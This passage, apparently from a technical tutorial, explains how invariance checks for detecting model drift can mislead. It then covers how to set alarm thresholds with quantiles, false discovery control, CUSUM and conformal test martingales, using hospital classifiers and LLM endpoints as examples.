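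It is better to compare a few fixed items in the reports, such as the side, the tumour size and the diagnosis, because a word-by-word comparison would flag harmless rewording. Even these items can vary between identical requests, and the engineer can measure this variation by sending some notes twice unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the items differ in 2% of these pairs and in 5% of the pairs where she swapped left and right. The swap then accounts for only about three of the five percentage points. If both rates later rise by the same amount, the answers have become more variable in general, and the model may handle the swap as well as before.

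These checks cover both the hospital's notes and the provider's model, which a fixed probe set does not. They cost more, since every test adds at least one full-length request, but checking a random sample of notes keeps the cost down. Someone has to read a few of the transformed notes, because swapping words automatically can change more than intended. For example, swapping "left" and "right" would turn "No tumour was left after surgery" into "No tumour was right after surgery", and a strange report on that sentence would not be evidence of drift.

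## When do invariance checks mislead?

Invariance checks can mislead in ways other than a careless swap of "left" and "right". The rule can be false for some inputs, or a model can follow it and still give wrong answers. Some models cannot break the rule because of their design. A rule that held when the hospital installed its classifier can also stop holding later.

### Rules that are false for some inputs

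Suppose a post office checks its digit reader by turning each image upside down and expecting the same answer. An upside-down 6 is a 9, so a perfect reader violates the rule on every 6 and every 9. If all ten digits are equally common, these two put the violation rate at 20% or more. If an engineer accepts that as the baseline and watches for increases, a large mailing to a district with many 9s in its postcodes would raise the violation rate even though the reader has made no mistakes. Tilting the images by ten degrees instead would avoid the problem.

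Whether an invariance rule holds also depends on the question the model is answering. Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side. The answer to "is there fluid in a lung?" should stay the same, the answer to "which lung?" should switch, and the answer to "is the heart in its usual place?" should change from yes to no. A check that requires the same answer after mirroring is therefore right only for the first question.

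Paraphrases can change the meaning by accident. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, gave a language model the premise "My car has four wheels" and asked whether "I own a car" follows. The model answered "yes", but when they replaced "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, it answered "unknown". The second answer is correct, because a four-wheeled vehicle need not be a car, but a check that assumed the replacement kept the meaning would count the changed answer as a fault. *PCS* (2025) uses a rule that is supposed to keep the meaning but turns "strongly criticized" into "didn't weakly criticize", which is also true of somebody who said nothing.

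*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) measured how often such mistakes occur. The researchers applied 36 rules to three language models, all now old, in about 560,000 tests, and the models violated the rules in 18% of them. They then read 967 violations by hand (937 according to the paper's introduction) and judged 62% to be genuine faults and about 38% to be false. They drew three violations from each combination of model, task and rule, which gives rare kinds as much weight as common ones, so the false share in everyday use could be quite different. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind these tests, puts the false share between 0% and 70%, depending on the rule and the task.

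The most common cause of false violations was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. One rule, which adds spelling mistakes, turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false violations arose because the software compared answers incorrectly. It failed to recognise that two ways of saying the answer was unknown meant the same thing, and it treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of how Charles II was related to Charles I.

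Repeating each failed test and keeping only the violations that recur every time would filter out a larger share of genuine violations than of false ones caused by a bad transformation. When Cho and colleagues ran failed tests ten times, 46% of the violations caused by a bad transformation recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of genuine ones. The filter would work better against false violations caused by mistakes in comparing answers, at most 11% of which recurred every time.

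False violations also make up a larger share as models improve. Suppose a rule is false for 2% of inputs, and every model correctly changes its answer on those. If a weak model wrongly changes its answer on another 8% of inputs, 20% of its violations are false. If a strong model does so on only another 1%, the false share is 67%. The 38% measured on older models may therefore be too low for current ones, unless the transformations have also improved.

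A steady rate of false violations does a drift monitor little harm, because the baseline includes them too. They mislead when their rate changes, as with the 9s in the post. A change in the tool that rewrites the text can also shift the rate. For their more complicated rules, Cho and colleagues had a language model write the altered inputs. A hospital that rents a model for this job could see its violation rate jump because the provider updated the rewriting model, even though the monitored model stayed the same. Using fixed code, or a downloaded model whose weights never change, avoids this.

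Formal logic offers a stricter way to build the rules. Zhou and colleagues start with statements in logical notation, apply a law that preserves their truth, and have a language model translate the result into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which violated the rules in 21% to 29% of cases. In a sample of 360 violations, they found five false ones, or 1.4%. However, GPT-5.4 screened the sample first, and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged. Any bad translation that GPT-5.4 missed was counted as a genuine fault, so the true share of false violations could be higher. The method is also hard to apply to text without a clear logical form, such as "no malignancy seen, but the sample is small".

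Excluding known exceptions one at a time may not eliminate false alarms. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case from ordinary software testing. A rule for programs that read YAML, a text format often used for settings files, looked valid but failed for block scalars, YAML's notation for multi-line text. The researchers gave ChatGPT the cause of the failure and an example, then asked it to repair the test. The repaired test mostly handled inputs that resembled the example, and other false alarms remained.

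### Models that are consistent and wrong

A classifier that labels every slide "no tumour" never violates the rule that rotating a slide should not change its label. If its confidence is always 0.99, its effective invariance, which combines agreement with confidence, is 0.99 out of a possible 1. If 10% of the slides show a tumour, the classifier is 90% accurate but misses every tumour.

Drift can make a working classifier give every input the same answer, which lowers its violation rate. Suppose a software update makes the image library return a black picture for every slide. The classifier's answer never changes, so its violation rate falls from 4% to zero. A monitor that reacts only to increases would miss this failure. If the rate were still 4%, the engineer would expect 20 violations in 500 slides, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.96⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 700 million. She should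 therefore set the alarm to react to falls as well as rises.

She can also add a rule that requires the answer to change. This is the second most common type among the 191 rules Cho and colleagues collected, after rules that expect the same answer. For example, she could paste a patch of confirmed tumour into a healthy slide and expect the answer to switch to "tumour". A classifier that always answers "no tumour" would fail this check every time.

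More often, a model makes the same mistake on the original and the altered copy. Cho and colleagues could count how often this happened because they had labels for the original inputs. Their figures are clearest for a task with only three possible answers: the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model's original answer was wrong in about 29% of tests, and the check found no violation in roughly four-fifths of those.

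Some rules are also too weak to catch many errors. Under one rule, if a first sentence implies both a second and a third, the model should not say that the second contradicts the third. The models almost never broke this rule, although 27% of their original answers in those tests were wrong. The rule excludes only one of the three possible answers, so a model can choose the wrong one of the other two and still pass.

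More recent models have the same problem. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, both answers were wrong but no violation occurred in 9.8% to 29.4% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt.

In one case in their results, accuracy and the violation rate rose together. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek Reasoner was right on 61.8% of the original questions and violated the rules in 20.7% of tests. An instruction to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 72.4% and its violation rate to 29.4%, while the share of consistent wrong answers fell from 29.4% to 13.9%. One likely reason is that when a model used to get both versions of a question wrong and now gets one right, that counts as a new violation. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more weakly, with accuracy and violations each rising by about four points.

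Suppose a provider removes such an instruction from its system prompt to save computing time. Based on the DeepSeek figures, accuracy would fall by 11 points and the violation rate by nine. An alarm that also reacts to falls in the violation rate would go off, but an engineer who saw fewer violations as an improvement would dismiss it. To find errors that the model makes consistently, she needs labels for some of the inputs on which the answers agreed.

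### Models that cannot break the rule

A model can also pass because its design guarantees it. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2026), in *eCP*, describe a way to give any finished model an exact symmetry without retraining it. For the pathology classifier, the hospital would run f on all four orientations of a slide and average the probabilities:

f_avg(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)]

Here R is a rotation by 90 degrees. If someone rotates the slide before it reaches the classifier, f_avg averages f's outputs on the same four images in a different order, so the result is identical. Suppose f gives the four orientations tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.55 for all four orientations, so a rotation check on f_avg finds no violation, even though f itself favours tumour in two orientations and no tumour in the other two.

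Exact symmetry does not guarantee accuracy, as results from Bousias and colleagues show. They used averaging to narrow the uncertainty ranges around predictions of where pedestrians will walk. If a pedestrian's past path rotates, the predicted path should rotate with it, and averaging over eight directions enforces this. For a predictor called TUTR, averaging reduced the mean error from 1.83 to 1.12 on one dataset but raised it from 0.43 to 0.49 on another. The averaged model obeyed the rule for all eight rotations on both datasets, so counting violations could not have shown that accuracy improved on one and fell on the other.

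When the symmetry comes from averaging, the engineer can compare the separate answers before averaging them. The hospital has already computed these answers, and a spread from 0.1 to 0.9 is a clear warning about that slide. Some networks have the symmetry built into their structure and produce no separate answers, so the engineer needs a different transformation. Deng and colleagues suggest that scores based on removing colour may still track accuracy, even for a network with built-in rotation invariance. But stain colour carries information on pathology slides, so a pathologist would have to confirm that changing it does not change the diagnosis.

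A check that always finds zero violations on a symmetric network is useful only for detecting when the vendor replaces that network with an ordinary one, because violations will then appear.

Data augmentation has a similar but weaker effect. Training a network on rotated copies of images directly rewards it for giving the same answer in every orientation, which can lower the violation rate without an equal gain in accuracy. The heavily augmented networks mentioned earlier, which left the usual trend on the misclassified photographs, were 14 versions of ResNet-50. Deng and colleagues compared them with three versions trained on more real images instead, and those three stayed on the trend.

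This comparison covers 17 versions of one type of network, and Deng and colleagues call it an initial observation. But it suggests that an engineer who estimates accuracy from invariance could misjudge it on the hardest images. She could ask the vendor which transformations its developers used in training and run her checks with different ones. She should be just as careful if slides start arriving from another country, because the study did not cover geographic changes.

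### When the world stops obeying the rule

An invariance rule can be true for years and then become false. Suppose a camera looks straight down on a conveyor belt, and a classifier decides whether each carton is fit to ship. Cartons arrive facing in every direction, so rotating the picture by 180 degrees should not change the answer. Then a technician moves the camera to the side of the belt. The same rotation now makes an upright carton appear upside down, and an upside-down carton of milk is not fit to ship, so a correct classifier should change its answer.

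A change in policy can make an invariance check misleading. A bank might check that its loan model gives the same decision whether or not an applicant has owned a home before. If the government then starts to guarantee loans to first-time buyers, the bank loses less when one of them fails to repay, so previous home ownership should affect the decision.

The check now misleads whether or not the bank retrains its model. If the bank retrains it to account for the guarantee, violations rise and trigger an alarm just as the model becomes correct. If the bank does nothing, the old model still satisfies the old rule, so no alarm goes off while it turns down applicants it should accept. The second case is a concept shift, and the check cannot detect it because the engineer wrote the old standard into the rule.

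Real symmetries are often only approximate. Amarel, Rudolf and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry constrained neural networks for detection and localization of damage*, mounted four sensors near the corners of a square aluminium plate. Each sensor in turn sent a vibration through the plate to the other three, and a neural network used the signals to locate a weight that stood in for damage. On a perfectly symmetric plate, a quarter turn is equivalent to renumbering the sensors, so the predicted location should turn with it. But manufacturers roll the metal in one direction, which affects how vibrations travel, and the sensors differ slightly from one another.

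The researchers trained three networks. One obeyed the symmetry exactly and had an average error of 2.93 millimetres, and one with no symmetry in its design had an error of 2.98. The third started out symmetric but could learn small departures from symmetry, and it had the lowest error, 2.58. Near the edge of the tested area, this network violated the symmetry by about 80 millimetres, although 99.9% of its predictions on real signals were within 13.4 millimetres of the true location. The likely reason is that renumbering the sensors produces signals that the real plate would never give, so the network's answers to them have little to do with its accuracy on real signals. An engineer who ranked the networks by how much they violated the symmetry would have chosen the exactly symmetric one over the most accurate one.

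Amarel and colleagues did not move the sensors after training, so they measured an imperfect symmetry rather than one that broke during use. The main safeguard against being misled by a symmetry that breaks during use is to write down why each rule should hold, for example "the camera looks straight down", and to review the rule whenever somebody changes that condition. If violations jump after a new camera, a new policy or a retrained model, engineers should check the rule before blaming the model.

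### Testing a rule before relying on it

The most direct test is to label transformed examples. The engineer gives a pathologist 300 rotated slides without the originals and compares the new diagnoses with the old ones. She also includes some unrotated slides, because pathologists do not always agree with their own earlier readings. Even if rotation changes none of the diagnoses, the rule could be false for a few slides. But if it were false for 1% of slides, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she can be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%.

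These slides should be a random sample of all inputs, including those on which the classifier's two answers agreed. Cho et al. and Zhou et al. checked only violations by hand. That shows how many violations are false, but not how often a transformation changes the correct answer, because if the correct answer changes and the model's answer stays the same, there is no violation to check. Sampling each tissue type separately also helps, since exceptions can be concentrated in one type of input, as in the YAML case.

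Next, the engineer measures each rule's baseline violation rate. In the tests by Cho and colleagues, average rates ranged from almost zero to 80%. The highest rate came from a rule that swapping the two names in a one-way relation, such as parent and child, should reverse the relation. With a baseline of 80%, even a complete failure could raise the rate by only 20 percentage points.

A pooled violation rate can also change when the mix of rules changes. On average, the models tested by Zhou and colleagues violated rules that rearranged the premises in 16% of cases and rules that reworded the conclusion in 34%. A monitor that used both kinds equally would have a baseline of 25%. If it began to use rules that reworded the conclusion for 70% of its tests, the rate would rise to almost 29% without any drift.

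The last step is the trial on deliberately altered slides suggested earlier. If the slides have known diagnoses, the engineer can also compare the violation rate with the harm each fault causes. In a hypothetical example, the classifier normally misses 5% of tumours and has a violation rate of 4%.

| Fault introduced | Tumours missed | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4% |
| Blurred images | 30% | 9% |
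| New stain that makes tumours look healthy | 60% | 4% |
| Every image black | 100% | 0% |

The rotation check detects the blurring, and it detects the black images if the alarm also reacts to falls. It doesn't detect the new stain, which makes the classifier miss 60% of tumours. Pasting a tumour into a healthy slide and checking whether the answer changes could reveal this fault, but only if the pasted tumour has the new stain. A pathologist would therefore first have to confirm at least one tumour on a newly stained slide.

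## How is a threshold set so that false alarms stay rare?

Each of these monitors needs an alarm threshold. Setting one for a chosen false alarm rate is fairly simple for a single test but much harder for a monitor that runs every hour for years.

### A threshold for one test

Detectron and D3M set their thresholds at a high quantile of the values measured on unchanged batches. For example, an engineer who has measured disagreement rates on 99 such batches could raise an alarm whenever a new batch's rate exceeds the fifth-highest, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

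The 5% is an average over all the reference samples she might have collected. Her actual sample gives one fixed threshold, whose false alarm rate may be higher or lower. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that if there are n reference values and the threshold is the ℓ-th highest, this rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. With 99 values and the threshold at the fifth-highest, the rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and about one engineer in 40 would get a rate above 10%. With 999 values and the threshold at the 50th-highest, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

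The false alarm rate has a relative error of roughly 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of reference values at or beyond the threshold, so a threshold for very rare alarms needs a very large reference sample. With 1,600 reference values and a target rate of 1%, ℓ is only 16, and Bates and colleagues note that the true rate could still be above 1.5%.

Correlated observations also make the usual standard error too small. Suppose the 500 slides in a batch come from 50 patients with ten slides each, and two slides from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The batch is then equivalent to only 500/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 91 independent slides, and the standard error is about 2.3 times what the usual formula gives. In the earlier rotation check, 35 violations in 500 slides were 3.4 standard errors above the reference rate. With this correlation, they would be only about 1.5 standard errors above it, which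 is not unusual.

Taking the quantile over whole batches avoids this error if the reference batches contain the same kind of clusters. But collecting 99 weekly batches takes almost two years. A permutation test that shuffles patients instead of slides needs much less data. An API's answers may vary with the time of day because the server's load varies, so both sides of a comparison should cover the same hours. The 24-hour windows that Chauvin and colleagues compared meet this condition.

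### What repetition does

A test at the 5% level, run every hour on an unchanged model, gives an average of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Running the same test on all 189 endpoints in the field study of log probability tracking would give about 227 false alarms a day.

The averages of 1.2 and 227 hold even if the tests are related, but the 71% figure assumes they are independent. When two windows of 24 responses move forward by one hour, the new comparison shares 47 of its 48 responses with the previous one. False alarms therefore tend to come in runs, with longer quiet periods between them.

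Repeatedly testing a growing sample has a similar effect. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of ones and zeros in which 60% were ones. They calculated a standard lower confidence limit for that share, designed to be too high 10% of the time. It met this target when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the proportion of streams in which it had been too high at least once quickly rose above 10%.

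The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 189 endpoints in one day below 5%, the engineer would divide 0.05 by the day's 4,536 tests and raise an alarm only when a p-value is at most 0.000011. The correction is valid even when the tests are dependent, but too small a sample cannot produce a p-value that low. A conformal p-value is never below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference values, so she would need at least 90,719 of them. A permutation test comparing ten old responses with ten new ones can barely reach the threshold. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 responses into two groups of ten, and the most extreme split and its mirror image give a p-value of 2/184,756, or 0.0000108.

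A monitor with no end date is even harder, because the engineer has to spread the 5% over infinitely many tests. She could allow test number i an error probability of 0.05 × 6/(π²i²), since these amounts add up to 5%. Test number 1,000 would then get about three in 100 million. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this scheme on their simulated stream, recalculating the limit after every 25 values. At every sample size, it gave looser limits than a method based on betting, the idea behind the test martingales described below. Bonferroni is wasteful here because it counts every test as a fresh chance of error, even though the tests reuse most of the same data.

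### Many streams at once

An engineer who watches 189 endpoints may accept a few false alarms if most alarms are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, where the share counts as zero if there are no alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen level α. The engineer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and raises an alarm for the first k.

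Suppose the five smallest of 189 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007, 0.0010 and 0.02, and the rest are larger than 0.05. At a level of 5%, the limits for the first five are about 0.00026, 0.00053, 0.00079, 0.00106 and 0.00132. The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so she flags the first four endpoints. Only the first p-value meets the Bonferroni limit for 189 tests, which is about 0.00026.

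The procedure can fail when p-values are related in certain ways, but Bates and colleagues prove that it works for conformal p-values that share a reference sample. However, the 5% is again an average over possible reference samples.

Controlling the false discovery rate across endpoints does not stop false alarms from accumulating over repeated runs. If no endpoint has changed, every alarm is false, so each run has up to a 5% chance of raising at least one false alarm. With hourly runs, up to 1.2 runs a day would do so on average, which is far better than 227 false alarms a day but still not rare.

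### CUSUM adds up small deviations

Repeated separate tests also throw away information, because a run of mildly suspicious days counts for nothing if no single day reaches the threshold. Factories faced the same problem when they checked whether a production process was still in order. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, trace this work back to the 1920s and 1930s. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which carries evidence over from one day to the next. In its simplest form, it starts at W₀ = 0 and follows the recursion

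W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + z_n − k).

Here z_n is the number of standard errors by which day n's violation rate exceeds the reference rate. The engineer usually sets k to half the rise she wants to detect, and raises an alarm when W_n reaches a threshold h. For example, with 500 independent slides a day and a reference rate of 4%, a rise of one standard error takes the rate to about 4.9%. To detect a rise of that size, she sets k to 0.5. On days without drift, z_n − k averages −0.5, so W_n stays near zero. After the rise it averages +0.5, so W_n climbs. Without the maximum with zero, a long run of days without drift would push W_n far below zero and hide a later rise.

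For example, let z be 0.3, −0.8, 1.4, 0.9, 2.1, 1.2 and 1.8 on seven successive days. The sum is then 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.9, 3.6 and 4.9, and with h = 4 the alarm goes off on the seventh day. A separate test each day at the 1% level would have raised no alarm, because z never reached the required 2.3 standard errors.

Two averages describe such a chart. The average time between false alarms, or average run length, is how long the monitor runs on unchanged data before it raises an alarm. The detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. Raising the threshold increases both. A standard approximation for independent, normally distributed daily values gives these figures:

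| Threshold h | Average days between false alarms | Average delay in days after a rise of one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 940 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16.3 |

Raising h by one multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only two days to the detection delay. An engineer can therefore make false alarms very rare with little added delay, provided the assumptions hold.

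If she knows the distribution of the data before and after the change, she can replace z_n − k with the log likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the observation is under the new distribution than under the old one. Volkhonskiy and colleagues cite proofs that this version has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms. But a hospital rarely knows what drift will look like. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as an alternative to their own threshold rule, but have not tried it.

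Published detection delays are not always comparable because papers measure them differently. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) averages the delay for a change at a given time, counting only runs with no false alarm before the change. Another common measure is the longest such average over all possible times of change, which can be much longer.

### Betting against the claim that nothing has changed

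The figures in the table depend on the normal distribution. A test martingale gives a limit on false alarms without assuming any particular distribution.

Imagine that the engineer bets against the claim that nothing has changed. She starts with a capital of 1 and stakes all of it on each new conformal p-value, p, which multiplies her capital by

1 − (p − 0.5).

A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the bettor's capital by 1.45, a p-value of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. This makes her capital a test martingale, a running measure of evidence that is not expected to grow unless there is drift.

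If drift makes every p-value 0.05, her capital is 1.45¹² ≈ 86 after 12 observations and 1.45¹³ ≈ 125 after 13, so it passes 100 at the thirteenth. Together, the 13 p-values are strong evidence of drift, even though no single one is.

The engineer can raise an alarm when her capital reaches a set threshold. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that the capital ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Suppose nothing has changed, and she starts with 1 and stops betting as soon as she has 100. Every bet is fair, so her final capital cannot average more than 1, which means she can reach 100 at most 1% of the time. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, even if she checks after every slide for years, and she needs no further correction for repeated checks.

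Any other bet is allowed if its factor is never negative and averages 1 over p-values between 0 and 1. The bet above is cautious. Its factor never exceeds 1.5, so even if every p-value were zero, the capital would take 12 observations to reach 100. In one simulation, *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) uses the factor 0.15 × p^(−0.85), which multiplies the capital by about 53 when p is 0.001, but by only 0.27 when p is 0.5.

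The engineer can also divide her capital among several bets. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use the Simple Jumper strategy, which starts with three equal shares. It bets one share on small p-values and one on large p-values, and leaves the third unbet. Before each observation, it takes 1% of the total capital and divides it equally among the three, so no share ever runs out. A poorly chosen bet delays the alarm, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

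### Which p-values make the bet fair

Without drift, the bet is fair only if each p-value is uniformly distributed given all the earlier ones. This requires exchangeable data and independent p-values.

As with iDECODe, ranking every new slide against the same 999 stored slides does not produce independent p-values, because an unlucky reference sample affects all of them. Bates and colleagues show that any two p-values computed against the same n reference values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.001 here. The effect of this small correlation builds up when the engineer combines many p-values. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's method, which CODiT uses, at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. With large samples and three times as many new observations as reference values, the actual rate was 20.5%. For the worst tenth of reference samples, it was above 71%. A monitor that runs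 for years will eventually exceed that three-to-one ratio by a wide margin.

The usual repair is to rank each observation among all observations so far, including itself. For the n-th observation,

p_n = (number with a higher score + θ × number with the same score) / n,

where θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform. Knowing that the third slide was the strangest of the first three reveals nothing about where the fourth will rank. The engineer can put her 999 stored slides at the start of the stream, so the first live slide has a rank among 1,000. Volkhonskiy and colleagues save computing time by scoring every observation against a fixed training set and updating only the ranks.

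But this repair also lets drifted slides join the comparison group, where they gradually start to look normal. Vovk and colleagues tested martingales on a stream that switched from white wines to red after 1,100 observations. In one run, the capital stopped growing about 900 observations after the switch, so a weak signal may never reach the threshold.

Another fix keeps the reference sample fixed but raises the p-values to allow for an unlucky sample. With 1,000 reference values, one adjustment by Bates and colleagues raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The adjusted p-values are valid at every threshold for at least 90% of reference samples. If the engineer uses a bet that returns more for smaller p-values and sets the alarm at 100, her risk of ever having a false alarm is at most 11%, the sum of 10% for an unlucky reference sample and 1% from Ville's inequality.

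Neither repair makes the data exchangeable. If biopsies from one clinic always arrive on Mondays, the order of the slides carries information even without drift. Vovk and colleagues suggest shuffling new observations in batches before adding them to the stream. Shuffling each week's slides would remove the Monday pattern but not ordinary differences between weeks, and it would delay any alarm until the week's batch is complete.

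For some monitors, the engineer can bet without p-values. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends the approach to other quantities, such as the average of values that lie within fixed limits. A violation rate is such an average, since each slide counts as 0 or 1. Suppose she multiplies her capital by 1.75 for every violation and by 0.96875 for every slide without one. If the chance of a violation is 4%, the factor averages 0.04 × 1.75 + 0.96 × 0.96875 = 1, so the bet is fair. The 35 violations in 500 slides would multiply her capital by about 124, enough to pass 100. The bet requires only that the chance of a violation on the next slide is never above 4%, whatever came before, so the slides need not be exchangeable. Several slides from one patient could still break that condition. If the 4% is an estimate, she should bet against a cautious upper limit, such as 5.5%.

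### Capital shrinks while nothing happens

Without drift, the average value of a test martingale stays at 1, but a typical run shrinks towards zero, and a few rare runs with very large gains keep the average up. For example, with the bet 1 − (p − 0.5), a gain of 45% followed by a loss of 45% leaves 1.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.80 of the capital. After 100 observations without drift, the typical capital is about 0.011. The Simple Jumper loses capital more slowly, but in simulations by Vovk and colleagues its median capital after a million observations was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰.

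The engineer has to win back these losses before the alarm can go off. Without any losses, reaching the threshold of 100 takes 13 p-values of 0.05. It takes 25 after 100 quiet observations and 135 after 1,000.

CUSUM avoids this by never letting the capital start a round below 1. If f(p) is the factor for a p-value p, the recursion is

γ_n = f(p_n) × max(γ_{n−1}, 1).

Taking logarithms gives Page's recursion again, with log f(p_n) in place of z_n − k. A related procedure, named after Shiryaev and Roberts, adds the capital of many bettors instead of following one:

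ψ_n = f(p_n) × (ψ_{n−1} + 1).

A new bettor with 1 unit of capital joins before each observation, and the alarm goes off when the bettors' combined capital reaches c. Because the bets are fair, the combined capital at the time of a false alarm equals, on average, the number of bettors who have joined. That capital is at least c, so the average time to a false alarm is at least c observations. CUSUM tracks only the richest bettor's capital, so with the same threshold it never raises an alarm earlier, and its average time to a false alarm is also at least c observations.

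### Lifetime limits and average intervals

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, while the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts thresholds guarantee a minimum average time until one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that a single rule cannot provide both a lifetime limit and a finite average time. The average can be finite only if a false alarm is certain to come eventually. If the chance of ever having one is 1%, the monitor never raises an alarm in 99% of cases without drift, so the average time is infinite.

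Long detection delays used to be a strong reason to accept occasional false alarms. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of an ordinary conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They reduce the delay by restarting the bet while keeping a lifetime limit on false alarms. The engineer divides her initial capital of 1 among new bets, one starting at each future observation. A bet that starts late has a small stake but has lost nothing during the time before the change. In one of their simulations, the stake for the k-th start is proportional to k^(−1.1).

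The table applies these rules to the earlier bet, assuming typical losses before the change and p-values of exactly 0.05 after it. Both lifetime methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. CUSUM has a threshold of 10,000, so it runs for at least 10,000 observations on average before raising a false alarm.

| Quiet observations before the change | One bet, lifetime limit | Restarted bets, lifetime limit | CUSUM, average interval |
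|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 135 | 40 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | about 122,000 | 60 | 25 |

CUSUM's delay does not depend on when the change comes. With restarts, the delay grows, but only with the logarithm of the time before the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a version of their method that also learns its scores from the data has, to a first approximation, the shortest possible delay for late changes.

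False alarms can be less regular than their average interval suggests. Vovk and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs without drift, using a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of one million. The average time to a false alarm was 1.125 million observations, but the standard deviation was almost as large, and a quarter of the alarms came before observation 320,000. In principle, a monitor could have a long average interval despite a high chance of an immediate false alarm, if its other runs were long enough. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas rule this out for their own method by proving that the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/c. With c = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 500 observations is at most 5%.

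An engineer can also limit the chance of a false alarm over a planned period, such as the time until the next scheduled retraining. Without drift, the p-values are uniform whatever the data look like, so she can find the threshold by simulating random numbers. Vovk and colleagues simulated 100,000 CUSUM monitors for a million observations each. Only 0.82% of them raised an alarm with a threshold of 400,000.

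The choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm takes the pathology classifier out of service, the hospital will want to limit false alarms over the classifier's lifetime or a planned period. If an alarm only prompts a check of 100 old reports, setting an average interval between false alarms is enough. For the 189 endpoints, one false alarm a month in total means an average interval of 189 × 24 × 30 = 136,080 hours for each endpoint, or about 15 years. With the cautious bet and p-values of 0.05, raising the CUSUM threshold from 10,000 to 136,080 increases the delay from 25 observations to 32.

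### Measured detection delays

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) changed the relation between inputs and correct answers in three data sets. They compared how long conformal martingales took to detect the change with how long the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas took, which tracks the model's errors directly. In this experiment, an error meant that the correct value fell outside the range the model predicted. The table gives the average delay in observations over 200 runs.

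| Data set | Martingale, lifetime limit of 1% | Error tracking, lifetime limit of 1% | Martingale, average interval of 20,000 | Error tracking, average interval of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 115 | 475 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 192 | 608 | 157 | 157 |
| Superconductors | 170 | 813 | 142 | 188 |

For the martingales, switching from a lifetime limit to an average interval shortened the delay by only 11% to 18%. For error tracking, it shortened the delay by about three-quarters. (Weighted martingales, which adapt to some changes in the inputs, had almost the same delays as ordinary ones.)

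The martingales detected drift more than three times as fast as error tracking when the threshold limited false alarms over the monitor's lifetime. When the threshold instead set the average interval between false alarms, their lead was much smaller, and on the bike-sharing data there was none. Some of the martingales' speed comes from testing a broader claim, since they can react to any departure from exchangeability, while error tracking reacts only when errors become more common. Both methods used labels in this experiment, so the delays do not apply to a hospital that has none.

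Vovk and colleagues compared scores on the wine data by measuring the median delay in detecting the switch from white wine to red, with 1,000 white wines as calibration data. The median delay was 51 to 721 observations for scores based on the model's errors, and 27 to 29 for a score that measured only the distance to the nearest training example. The distance score does not use labels, so it can trigger an alarm when the wines change in a way that does not affect the predictions.

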